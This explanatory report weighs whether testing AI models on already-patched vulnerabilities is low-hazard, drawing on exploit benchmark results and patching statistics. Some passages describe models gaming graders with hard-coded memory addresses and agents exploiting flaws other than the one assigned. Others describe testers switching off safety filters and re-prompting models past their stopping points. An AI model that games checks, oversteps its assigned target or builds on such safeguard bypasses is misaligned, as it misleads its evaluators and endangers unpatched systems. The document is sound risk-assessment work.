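# Whether n-day exploit testing of AI models is low-hazard

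## What is n-day exploit testing, and why is it called low-hazard?

N-day exploit testing measures how well an AI model can attack software. The tester picks a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed, gives the model a copy of the software from before the fix, and asks for code that breaks into that copy. Anthropic runs such tests on its Claude models, and since the spring of 2026 several university groups have published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that use the same method. Researchers who run the tests commonly argue that the work is safe because a patch already exists.

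### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. A CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability. For example, CVE-2024-2887 identifies a bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to achieve a real effect, such as running commands on the target. A proof of concept (PoC) only shows that someone can trigger the vulnerability. Here the term means an input that crashes the program, although security researchers often use it for working exploits too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a PoC establishes that a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it. A PoC can be far from a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the progression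 into 16 capabilities on five tiers. A model at the bottom has only reached the faulty lines of code. Further up, it can crash the program, then read and write parts of its memory, and at the top it can run code of its own choosing.

An n-day (some papers write "1-day") is a vulnerability that the software's maker has disclosed and fixed but that remains on every system without the fix. A zero-day is one that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a given system installing it. It often starts before users can get the update, because developers of open-source software publish the corrected code first and ship the update later. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days between those two steps for the Firefox fixes it studied. During the patch gap,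 an attacker can compare the software before and after the fix to find the bug, a technique called patch diffing.

A mitigation is a defence that makes whole kinds of exploit harder, whatever bug they use. One example is randomising where a program's code is loaded in memory.

### How a test runs

The tester chooses a bug with a public fix and builds the software twice, once from just before the fix and once from just after. The model gets the old build and a starting point, which is a crash input in some tests and the patch in others. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) supplies a crash input with a short description and withholds the patch by default, while Lee and Brumley supply the patch but no crash input. In the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues gave the model the public code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating and both builds. They removed the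 maintainers' test for the bug because it would have shown the model how to trigger it.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) gives the agent less information than any other version of the test so far. The agent receives two compiled programs, one old and one fixed, with the names and debugging information removed. It gets no source code or description of the flaw, so it has to work from the update alone, as an attacker would on the day a vendor releases one.

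The model then acts as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results by itself. It works in a container, a walled-off environment on the tester's computer, with a command line and usually some debugging tools. It reads code, tries an input on the old build, looks at what happened and tries again. Lee and Brumley stop a run after 300 turns. Xiao and colleagues allow three million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Some containers are more isolated than others. The Firefox agents had no internet access, whereas the agents in ExploitGym and CyberBinGym could fetch software packages through a proxy, which lets approved traffic out and blocks the rest.

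The grader usually checks for a crash first. It runs the model's input on the old and fixed builds and gives credit only if the old build alone crashes, because an input that crashes both has hit some other bug. To check for a real exploit, the grader puts a newly generated secret where the attacked program isn't permitted to read it. A model that returns the secret has, in principle, taken control of the program. In the Firefox test, the exploit also had to fail on the fixed build.

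Models try shortcuts, so graders need safeguards against them. Lee and Brumley run every submission in three rounds, changing the memory layout each time, and credit a capability only if it works in all three. 429 submissions failed this test because they relied on a hard-coded memory address. Wijayadi and colleagues read the transcripts of successful runs to make sure the agent had not obtained the secret by an easier route.

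The harness consists of the prompts, tools, target machines and grader. A test artifact is anything a test leaves behind, including the harness, the crash inputs, the exploits, the write-up and the transcripts of what the model tried.

Testers usually switch off the developer's safeguards. Commercial models have filters that block requests for attack code, so a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, no attempt made any progress, and in 88.2% of cases the block came before the model issued any commands. They therefore ran their main experiments under OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for approved security research. These programmes lift the filters but don't remove a model's trained tendency to refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times.

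Testers want to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, since a determined attacker may get round a filter or use a model that has none. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, kept prompting models that had stopped and reworded the models' notes so that "impossible" became "not yet achieved". On 21 V8 bugs, the Chinese open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro reached 67.0% of the ExploitBench capabilities this way, compared with 32.4% when each run ended the first time the model stopped. A good test thus runs a model in its most capable and least restrained state, with access to attack tools.

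### The claim and its conditions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected partners. The technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), walks through two exploits that the model wrote for old bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's developers had patched the bugs more than a year before, so, the team wrote, "we do not believe that publishing these exploit walkthroughs poses additional risk." They added that both exploits need permission to administer network settings, which is off by default and which most hardened machines disable.

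That judgement is the second of two reasons for writing about n-days. The first is that they cause a large fraction of real-world harm. Many systems remain unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues call n-days "in some ways" the more dangerous case, because attackers can use the patch to find the bug. Axios, in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), likewise reported that most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched.

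The two items are barely compatible. N-days as a class can do great damage, while two particular ones that are more than a year old and require an unusual permission add almost none. The low-hazard argument then depends on their age and the permission, so it would not hold equally for a vulnerability patched last week.

Wang and colleagues made a broader claim a month later. Every bug in ExploitGym had an upstream patch before they included it, so they concluded that the dataset "does not pose an immediate risk to the software ecosystem". They set no minimum age. An upstream patch is one in the maker's own source code, and users may not have installed it. The claim covers the dataset, which consists of the builds, descriptions and crash inputs that the agents start from, but not the exploits that the agents write. If the tests turn up unknown vulnerabilities or techniques, the team promises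 to withhold the related material until a patch is out or 90 days have passed.

Others have used the same reasoning with different conditions. Lee and Brumley cite their use of historical bugs with available patches and a separate, containerised machine. They also report that, to the best of their knowledge, the models produced no new zero-days. Xiao and colleagues used only Firefox bugs whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. *VEX-Bench* (2026) uses public CVEs, and its agents only have to judge whether a known flaw is reachable in a given program, not exploit it.

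Two papers from the autumn of 2026 share this premise but make different decisions about what to release. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of business-logic errors in applications, includes only disclosed bugs with public fixes and releases a PoC for each one, for use in isolated environments. (Here, "PoC" has a wider meaning than a crash.) Kang and colleagues also use only disclosed bugs with patches, in containers, but they do not release their exploits.

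### The case for calling it low-hazard

N-day exploit testing is called low-hazard partly because a fix exists, so the owner of an exposed system can usually remove the danger by installing it, which is impossible with a zero-day. The test also reveals no secret flaw. Once a vendor ships a patch, attackers can compare the old and fixed versions of the program to find the bug, and models given the same material do this very effectively. Wijayadi and colleagues audited the 26 successful exploit runs in their benchmark and found that in 17 of them, the differences between the two versions pointed directly to the bug the agent exploited. On this view, the vendor unavoidably released the sensitive information with the patch, and the tester only worked from it.

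Crash inputs are often public too. Google's syzbot, an automated bug-finder for the Linux kernel, publishes small programs that trigger the bugs it reports. Google's kernelCTF reward scheme supplies complete exploits with explanations, which for their benchmark Wang and colleagues reduced to code that only triggers the bug. Lee and Brumley note that many V8 patches include a test that triggers the bug. Some of the ExploitGym bugs came without a crash input, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each. Building the benchmark therefore created some material that was not in its sources.

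The practice also existed before AI researchers adopted it. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit for a given bug in a deployed version of V8, even if the bug is an n-day. Security teams can use exploits to decide which patches are urgent. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code alone, they might have thought that a standard mitigation made one flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the mitigation did not apply.

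A test exploit also usually needs more work before it can be used in a real attack. Lee and Brumley's scores exclude the work of making an exploit evade security software and stay on a victim's machine, and of making it reliable when the attacker does not know the target's exact version. Xiao and colleagues ran their Firefox exploits against only the browser's JavaScript engine.

Attackers also leave most disclosed vulnerabilities alone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a known-exploited catalog (KEV), a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks, and only a small minority of CVEs ever appear on one. This is weaker evidence of low hazard than it seems, because testers favour serious memory errors in widely used software, which also appeal to attackers.

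The comparison with zero-day testing is probably the strongest part of the case. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search for unknown bugs and found thousands of severe ones, more than 99% of them unpatched at the time of writing. They had to hire outside experts to check the reports, disclose the bugs to the software makers and keep the details secret. For some bugs they published only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will let them prove later what they had found. Until the makers ship fixes, a leak would give attackers flaws that users couldn't yet patch.

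N-day tests don't build up such a collection as long as the model sticks to the bug it was given, but often it doesn't. Agents in ExploitGym regularly took control of the target through a different flaw, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may already know some of the weaknesses of older software. Many of these other flaws may well be old bugs too, but a tester cannot assume so without checking.

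Zero-day testing has an advantage as a measurement because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a bug that nobody knew about. On a few of the old Linux bugs, Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to exploit walkthroughs published by others. N-day testing is less hazardous, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised some of the answers.

### Safe to run, safe to keep, safe to publish

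"Safe" can mean three different things in these arguments, and a patch bears on each of them differently.

A test is safe to run if the agent stays in its container and attacks only the target it was given. A patch for the target bug does not help ensure this. The container, the proxy and the tester's network may also have flaws, and the tester is asking a capable model, with its filters off, to find a way into a machine. Safety during the test therefore depends on isolation, which is why many of the ethics statements mention containers alongside patches.

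Test artifacts are safe to keep if a leak would do little damage. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview attempt exploits for 40 Linux bugs, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. They wrote up two of them. All 40 bugs came from a list filed in 2024 and 2025, so by April 2026 some of the others may have been fixed for only a few months. The argument that n-days are low-hazard because they are old would apply less well to those. Transcripts need the same care as exploits, because a failed run can contain most of the work towards a successful one, or a lead to a flaw the tester never asked about.

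Publishing an artifact gives it to everyone, and the publisher cannot take it back. Researchers also differ in how much they publish. Xiao and colleagues reported counts, times and costs for their exploits. Lee and Brumley put their code and containers online, along with transcripts from the publicly available models but not from Mythos Preview. *Discovery or Memorization?* released PoCs, and Carlini and colleagues printed full walkthroughs. The existence of a patch may justify publishing some of these materials but not others.

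### A measure of added harm

To compare such cases, this report uses a simple measure of its own, which does not come from the literature. Added harm is the harm an artifact causes beyond what attackers would have done without it. As a rough product:

added harm ≈ exposed systems × chance of use × saving

"Exposed systems" is the number of machines on which the artifact would still work because they lack the fix and have the settings the exploit needs. "Chance of use" is the likelihood that attackers will use the artifact. "Saving" is the share of their time, money and skill that it spares them, which is zero if they already have a working exploit and close to one if they could hardly have built it themselves. Because the terms are multiplied, the result is small if any one of them is near zero. Exact figures will rarely be available, so the measure is mainly useful for showing which term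 a given safety argument depends on.

The product depends heavily on the first term, as an invented example shows. Suppose an exploit works on a million machines when the patch comes out and on 20,000 a year later, a fifty-fold drop. If a walkthrough published at that point makes attackers ten times as likely to use the exploit, and the saving stays the same, the product is a fifth of what it was when the patch came out. Now suppose the machines are medical devices, which Xiao and colleagues say are often slow or difficult to patch, and 800,000 are still vulnerable after a year. The same walkthrough then makes the product eight times what it was when the patch came out.

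Systems that have the patch for the tested bug can still be at risk in two cases. If an artifact teaches a method that also works on other bugs, systems with those bugs are exposed too. And while a test is running, any system the agent can reach is at risk.

A patch reduces the number of exposed systems only as fast as owners install it. It also reduces the work an exploit saves attackers, because it already shows them where the bug is. The two conditions that Carlini and colleagues named, the age of the patch and the unusual permission, both limit how many systems are exposed, so their judgement depends on how many Linux machines were still vulnerable after a year, a figure they did not give. Wang and colleagues' claim about the ExploitGym dataset has stronger support than the reason they gave for it. Most of their crash inputs came from public sources, so the dataset would save an attacker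 little work even if nobody had installed a patch.

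## How often are already-fixed bugs still exploited?

Attackers use only a small share of all known vulnerabilities, but they keep using some of them for years after the fix. Sometimes they start exploiting a bug that had shown no sign of attack for a year or more. Government agencies and security firms record which vulnerabilities attackers have used, and companies that sell scanning software can see how long their customers take to patch. This evidence is better for fixed bugs as a group than for a particular bug, since a tester can rarely find out how many machines still lack a given fix.

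### The two catalogs

CISA launched its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021, along with a directive that told federal agencies to patch the listed bugs by set deadlines and report their progress. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The catalog is a fairly short work list for the US government. In 2025 CISA added 245 vulnerabilities from 99 vendors, mostly high-impact bugs in software that is common across federal agencies. The security firm VulnCheck added 884 from 518 vendors to its own list that year, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

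VulnCheck builds its catalog from public evidence of attacks. In 2025, 118 organisations, including security companies, researchers and software makers, were each the first to report at least one of the bugs. The firm also runs "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it puts online to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the newly catalogued bugs against the canaries, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A bug's absence from CISA's list is therefore poor evidence that attackers haven't exploited it.

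One weakness of the wider catalog is that its contents depend on who is looking for attacks. During 2025 VulnCheck started taking reports from another security company, CrowdSec, and in October it began adding data from its own canaries. New sensors like these can detect long-running attacks on an old bug, which then enters the catalog as newly exploited. Both catalogs also miss attacks that nobody reports and flaws that have no CVE. Neither counts victims, so a listing shows only that someone has used the bug.

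### What "patched" means

Developers fix a bug in the source code, then publish a release that contains the fix, and then each machine's owner installs it. If the bug is in a component such as the Linux kernel, every company that builds the component into a product also has to ship its own update. Even the step from source code to release can take weeks, as with the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied.

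Some machines never get the fix, sometimes because the manufacturer no longer supports them and releases it only for newer models. This is common enough among edge devices (the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways between an organisation's network and the internet) that CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported ones in early 2026.

AI researchers usually call a bug patched once a fix is in the source code or in a release. Some add conditions, such as a minimum of 90 days since the fix became public, but these don't measure whether owners have installed it. A bug can therefore count as patched on the day its fix appears, while nearly every machine that runs the software is still vulnerable.

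### How long installation takes

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, is the most widely used source of figures on breaches and patching. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from the twelve months to October 2025, and defines a breach as an incident in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen passwords, which had led the year before, fell to 13%.

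The 31% includes zero-days, so the share of breaches that began with an already-fixed bug is smaller. The sample also changes from year to year. For this edition, Verizon collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and a single campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of victims can raise the figure. The rise from 20% to 31% is probably less reliable than the finding that exploitation is now a leading way for attackers to get in.

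Verizon examined every bug from CISA's catalog, including those from earlier years, that scanners had found on the systems of more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations fully patched 26% of these bugs in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They patched only some of the affected machines in 58% of cases and none in 16%. The median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43, but this covers only bugs that organisations finished patching, so the typical wait across all the bugs is longer.

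Verizon mostly blames volume. The median organisation had 16 catalogued bugs to deal with in 2025, up from 11.

The security firm Qualys contributed more than a billion scanning records to the study, tracking each affected machine separately. Its analysis, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), reports that four weeks after CISA listed a bug, 35% of instances (roughly, one bug on one machine) were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The open share then leveled off at about 9%, or 47 million instances that seemed unlikely to be fixed soon. These numbers look much better than Verizon's 26% because they count individual instances rather than complete fixes. A company that patches 95 of its 100 machines has closed 95% of the instances but has not completely fixed the bug.

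Patching in the first week has hardly become faster. In each of the four years, 60% to 70% of instances were still open after a week, despite new tools and new government mandates. Verizon suggests this may be close to a limit for any process in which people must assess, schedule and approve each update.

The invented example of added harm above assumed that only 2% of the machines remained exposed after a year. If exposure levels off at 9% instead, and a walkthrough makes attackers ten times as likely to use the exploit, waiting a year reduces the product of exposure and likelihood of use by only a tenth.

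The 9% figure may be too low for many bugs, because Qualys's data come from organisations that pay for scanning, and the curve covers only bugs that CISA has publicly told people to fix. Such data largely exclude home routers and small websites, and owners have less reason to hurry to fix a bug that no one has listed. However, Qualys sells patching products, and Abbasi's conclusion that manual patching can no longer keep up helps to sell them, but Qualys's numbers match those that Verizon published.

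### Does a year make a bug safe?

Carlini and colleagues relied partly on the age of their two Linux bugs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) allows a rough test of that reasoning. For every bug with its first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, the firm calculated how long the CVE had been public. Its counts are shown below with those for 2025.

| Age of the CVE at first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
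|---|---|---|
| Not yet public, or public that day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

In the first half of 2026, 148 of the 495 newly exploited bugs (30%) had CVEs more than a year old. In 2025, 320 of 884 did (36%). So a bug can go more than a year without any known attack and then be attacked. A 90-day minimum age, like that of Xiao and colleagues, excludes even fewer of the newly exploited bugs than a one-year minimum would. The median age at first evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in early 2026, so roughly half of these bugs were already more than 90 days old.

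These percentages give the share of newly exploited bugs that are old, but a tester needs the share of old bugs that attackers go on to exploit, which is far smaller. VulnCheck calculates that the number of bugs added to its catalog in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period. With 495 additions, that implies about 35,000 new CVEs. The 148 older bugs would equal only 0.4% of that number, and the stock of CVEs more than a year old, built up over more than two decades, is several times larger. An old bug picked at random therefore has a very small chance of appearing as newly exploited in any given half-year.

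Testers prefer serious flaws, for which the chance of exploitation must be higher than for flaws picked at random, though the VulnCheck data do not show by how much. The table rules out the strong claim that a bug is no longer dangerous once its fix is a year old. It is compatible with the weaker claim that Carlini and colleagues made about two particular bugs.

A CVE's publication date can also differ from the patch date. A vendor may publish the CVE before the fix is ready, or fix a flaw quietly and get a CVE for it much later, which makes the bug look newer than its patch. VulnCheck itself issued the CVEs for 81 of the 884 bugs in 2025, and it warns that exploitation on the day of publication does not always mean a zero-day.

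Delays in detection have the opposite effect, making bugs look older when first exploited than they were. If attackers start using a bug after ten months and someone notices after fourteen, the bug is counted in the 1–2 year row. The sensors that VulnCheck added in 2025 probably caught a backlog of such cases, which may partly explain why the share of older bugs was higher that year than in early 2026.

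Content management systems, which people use to build and edit websites, accounted for a third of the bugs counted in early 2026, mostly in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck links the jump in exploited CVEs since 2024 to a few WordPress security companies that began issuing large numbers of CVEs for plugins. Because the counts include so much website software, the 30% figure can't be assumed to hold for browsers or operating-system kernels.

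The table leaves out bugs that attackers were already exploiting before the period began and never stopped exploiting. Verizon found that 991 of the 1,526 CVEs in CISA's catalog in February 2026 had shown some exploitation in the previous twelve months. Nearly half fell into a group that Verizon calls persistent, in which sensors detected attacks on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of the persistent bugs had CVEs from 2024 or 2025. Owners had had about two years' notice of the other 80%.

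For bugs with a history of attacks, the age of the patch is thus a poor guide for testers. The time since the last known attack is a better one. Verizon modelled about 1.4 million observations of roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years, and estimated how likely each was to see new exploitation within the next 30 days. The probability roughly halved after 30 days without a known attack, again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After about a year, it was no higher than for a bug that had never been exploited.

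Verizon attributes the decline to attackers' limited capacity to build exploits and maintain the infrastructure to scan for targets. The team adds that AI tools could change this by automating the work. If so, old bugs that are now rarely exploited would be worth attackers' time again, and six years of past data would understate the risk.

### Attacks that begin before the fix

Much of the evidence supports the view that n-day tests are low-hazard. Disclosures have increased recently, but attackers have not exploited more bugs quickly. VulnCheck found that CVE publications rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while entries in its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10%. About 200 bugs showed evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, compared with 196 in its 2024 comparison group and 194 in its 2025 group.

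Bugs found with AI's help also seem to be exploited at about the usual rate. By the end of June 2026, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 such bugs that VulnCheck could identify. Many of these bugs had been public for only a short time, though, and exploitation often comes to light long after publication.

*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security firm Rapid7, reports a less reassuring trend. Rapid7 counts only newly disclosed bugs with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, and it confirmed exploitation of 7 of them in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Better detection probably explains part of this twenty-fold rise. Still, VulnCheck's total could have stayed steady while exploitation shifted towards more serious bugs, which are the kind that AI tests use. Even after the rise, Rapid7 puts exploitation at only 0.8% of disclosures.

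Another argument for low hazard is that the worst attacks often start before a patch exists, so an exploit later built from the patch cannot have contributed to them. The best support for this comes from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant could identify the entry method, close to Verizon's 31%. The vulnerabilities Mandiant encountered most often were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

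Google's analysts also track the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the bug. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and they estimate −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began about a week before the patch on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures are hard to compare with VulnCheck's median of 80 days after publication because the two organisations count from different events and use different evidence. Google also reports a mean rather than a median, and a few bugs that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean below zero even when many others are first exploited long after the fix.

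Attacks that begin before a patch can continue after it. According to Mandiant, at least four groups had probably used the SAP bug as a zero-day before SAP released a fix in April 2025. Six more groups, several of them suspected of spying for China, then began using it against systems without the fix. At least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing server, before the July patches, and another three started doing so afterwards.

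How much harm a tester's exploit adds depends on which group gets it. It would add nothing for the four groups that already had an SAP exploit, but it could help latecomers considerably, and in both cases they outnumbered the groups known to have attacked first. The ratio may not be typical, because these are only two prominent bugs and the "at least" in Mandiant's counts allows for more early attackers. Still, both cases show that a bug's earlier use as a zero-day is no reason to assume new attackers won't exploit it after the patch is out.

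### Which products carry the risk

VulnCheck sorted its 884 bugs from 2025 by type of product. Edge devices had the most, with 191, followed by content management systems (163), open-source software (129), server software (104) and operating systems (66). Browsers had 8. In the first half of 2026, content management systems had the most. AI products, such as tools for building models and running agents, had 28 bugs in those six months, compared with 14 in all of 2025.

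Anyone on the internet can reach edge devices and websites. Edge devices are also valuable to intruders because they give access to the internal network, and many cannot run the security software that would detect an attack on an ordinary computer. Mandiant reports that owners commonly delay patching them because an update can interrupt the whole network and needs planning. The existence of a patch therefore gives particularly little assurance about bugs in these devices.

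AI exploit tests have mostly targeted software such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Browsers and operating systems together account for 74 of the 884 exploited bugs VulnCheck counted, or about 8%. On this count, the usual test targets make up a small share of real-world exploitation, which gives some support to the view that the testing is low-hazard.

But a count of bugs treats a flaw in a plugin used by a few thousand websites the same as a flaw in Windows. Memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory that it should not, are a minor part of VulnCheck's list by product. Yet Verizon's data show that in 2025, 89% of more than 12,000 organisations had at least one catalogued memory-safety bug that attackers were known to use. The browser and kernel tests largely involve bugs of this kind.

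The type of product also affects how well a patch date indicates the remaining risk. A browser bug may affect an enormous number of machines at first but far fewer after automatic updates. A flaw in an old firewall affects fewer machines, but many of them may stay vulnerable until someone throws them away. A one-year rule that is cautious for browser bugs would therefore be careless for old firewalls.

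### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. It replaces the 2021 directive that came with the catalog and an earlier directive on internet-facing systems. CISA's reasons included the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI helps to find and the shrinking time to fix them before attackers act, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

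According to ExecutiveGov, agencies have to rank each bug by whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the bug is in CISA's catalog, whether an attacker could fully automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports a three-day deadline for the most urgent combinations of these factors.

The directive binds civilian agencies of the executive branch. It does not apply directly to their contractors, although *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review the contracts of companies that run or support their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, made its own matching rules mandatory for cloud providers from 7 December 2026.

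Three days is a demanding target. Verizon's median was 43 days, and most organisations in the Qualys data needed more than a week to close even half of their open instances. The deadline shows how urgent CISA considers these bugs, but it is weak evidence of how fast agencies will fix them.

CISA's criteria are more informative for n-day testing than the deadline. CISA assumes that a fix is available and then considers exposure, known attacks, ease of automation and damage, but not the age of the patch. These criteria correspond fairly closely to the number of exposed systems and the chance of use in the measure of added harm. A bug that has had a patch for three years can still require urgent action if it meets them.

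Letting agencies defer lower-risk bugs makes sensible use of limited staff, since attackers will never touch most of those bugs. But it also means that a bug with no known attacks, which looks like the safest kind to test, may stay unpatched for longer on the systems of agencies that follow the rules. If a test produces a working exploit and the exploit gets out, the agencies' reason for waiting no longer holds.

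## How much does an AI-built exploit add to what attackers can already do?

A leaked or published exploit helps attackers only if they could not have built it themselves as soon or as cheaply. Until recently, building one took experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw whose public exploit took about two weeks to appear, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. At that pace, an exploit released on the day of the patch would have spared most attackers weeks of work. In tests, AI models now build exploits in hours or days for between a hundred and a few thousand dollars. A released exploit therefore saves much less work for attackers who have such a model, but about as much as before for those who don't.

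### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues published tests of Claude models, with the safeguards off, on two sets of patches. The first set was 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. This part of a browser is the most common way in for real attacks. Mozilla shipped the fixes in February and March. The team chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads fixes in the background and the user only has to restart it. The team did not give the models Mozilla's security advisory, the original crash input or the restricted bug report.

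Six models each tried three times to turn each patch into a crash. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 with 11 and Mythos Preview with 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes and was also the most consistent model. When the team ran 50 attempts on every bug, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of them, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

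The models then tried to turn the crashes into exploits that ran their own code. Mythos Preview wrote eight, the first in just under an hour and all within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none. These times make the models look somewhat faster than they were, because the team counted only the fastest successful attempt out of three for each bug.

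For the first bug that Mythos Preview exploited, Mozilla published the corrected code 18 days before it released the fixed version of Firefox. An attacker who had the model and started when the code appeared could have had a working exploit almost 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix. This scenario is hypothetical, since the team used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days.

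The second set was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows. It had 21 Windows kernel bugs from January and February 2026, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The model got what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a comparison of the two versions and the short public advisory. It worked on a live copy of Windows Server 2025 as a user with few rights. All the bugs let such a user take full control of the machine, but a real attacker would first need some other way to run programs on it.

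To grade a submission, the team rebuilt the model's code and ran it on a fresh virtual machine, then checked whether Windows had crashed or the user had gained full control. Another language model reran the code and looked for cheating.

Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 bugs to crash Windows within six hours, for about $2,200 in API charges. Opus 4.8 used 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full control. It built eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced most of the necessary parts in several runs but could not combine them.

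Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues say these ratings reflect what human researchers can do. An owner who delays patches because of such a rating may be assuming that the bugs are still hard to exploit when they no longer are.

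For comparison, the team looked at Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft update service that is probably faster than most patching arrangements. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. The team estimated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they tested. The Firefox exploits also ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so they did not face the rest of the browser's defences. The team goes beyond its results when it concludes that one person can turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This fits the Windows crashes, but Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the bugs in either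 set, and its eight Windows exploits cost several times as much.

### Working from compiled programs alone

CyberBinGym, by Wijayadi and colleagues, removes most of the help given in the Windows test. Its 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects, including software for processing images, handling network traffic and encrypting data. The agent compares the old and fixed programs, then has to attack a running copy of the old one in a separate container.

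OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.6, triggered the right bug in 88 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 5, triggered the right bug in 85 and completed an exploit in 6. The Chinese agent Kimi Code, using Kimi K3, triggered the right bug in 64 and completed no exploits.

Codex did much better when it had the fixed version of a program as well as the old one. On 20 of the tasks, it crashed 18 programs and exploited 5 with both versions, compared with 11 and 2 with only the old one. Luck may explain part of the difference, since Codex's results varied from run to run. Across three runs of 20 tasks, it exploited 11.7% of them in an average run and 25% in at least one run.

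Mitigations made a larger difference. The team took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with a fuller set of standard mitigations. Codex then exploited only two. Technical failures and chance also played some part in the drop.

These results suggest that a published exploit can save an attacker much more work than a published crash input. An attacker with a current agent can usually recreate a crash from the patch, so the crash input saves little work. But even the best agent failed to build a working exploit in 80 of the 100 tasks. Some of the 100 bugs may be impossible to exploit, but 22 are known to be exploitable because at least one agent succeeded on each. Of those 22, Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13, and Kimi K3 got no further on 17.

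### A complete attack with an open-weight model

Anthropic ran its own models with the safeguards off, and Wijayadi and colleagues had special access to commercial models. Most attackers have neither kind of access, but they can use an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Once someone runs a copy outside the developer's systems, the developer cannot block requests or watch for misuse.

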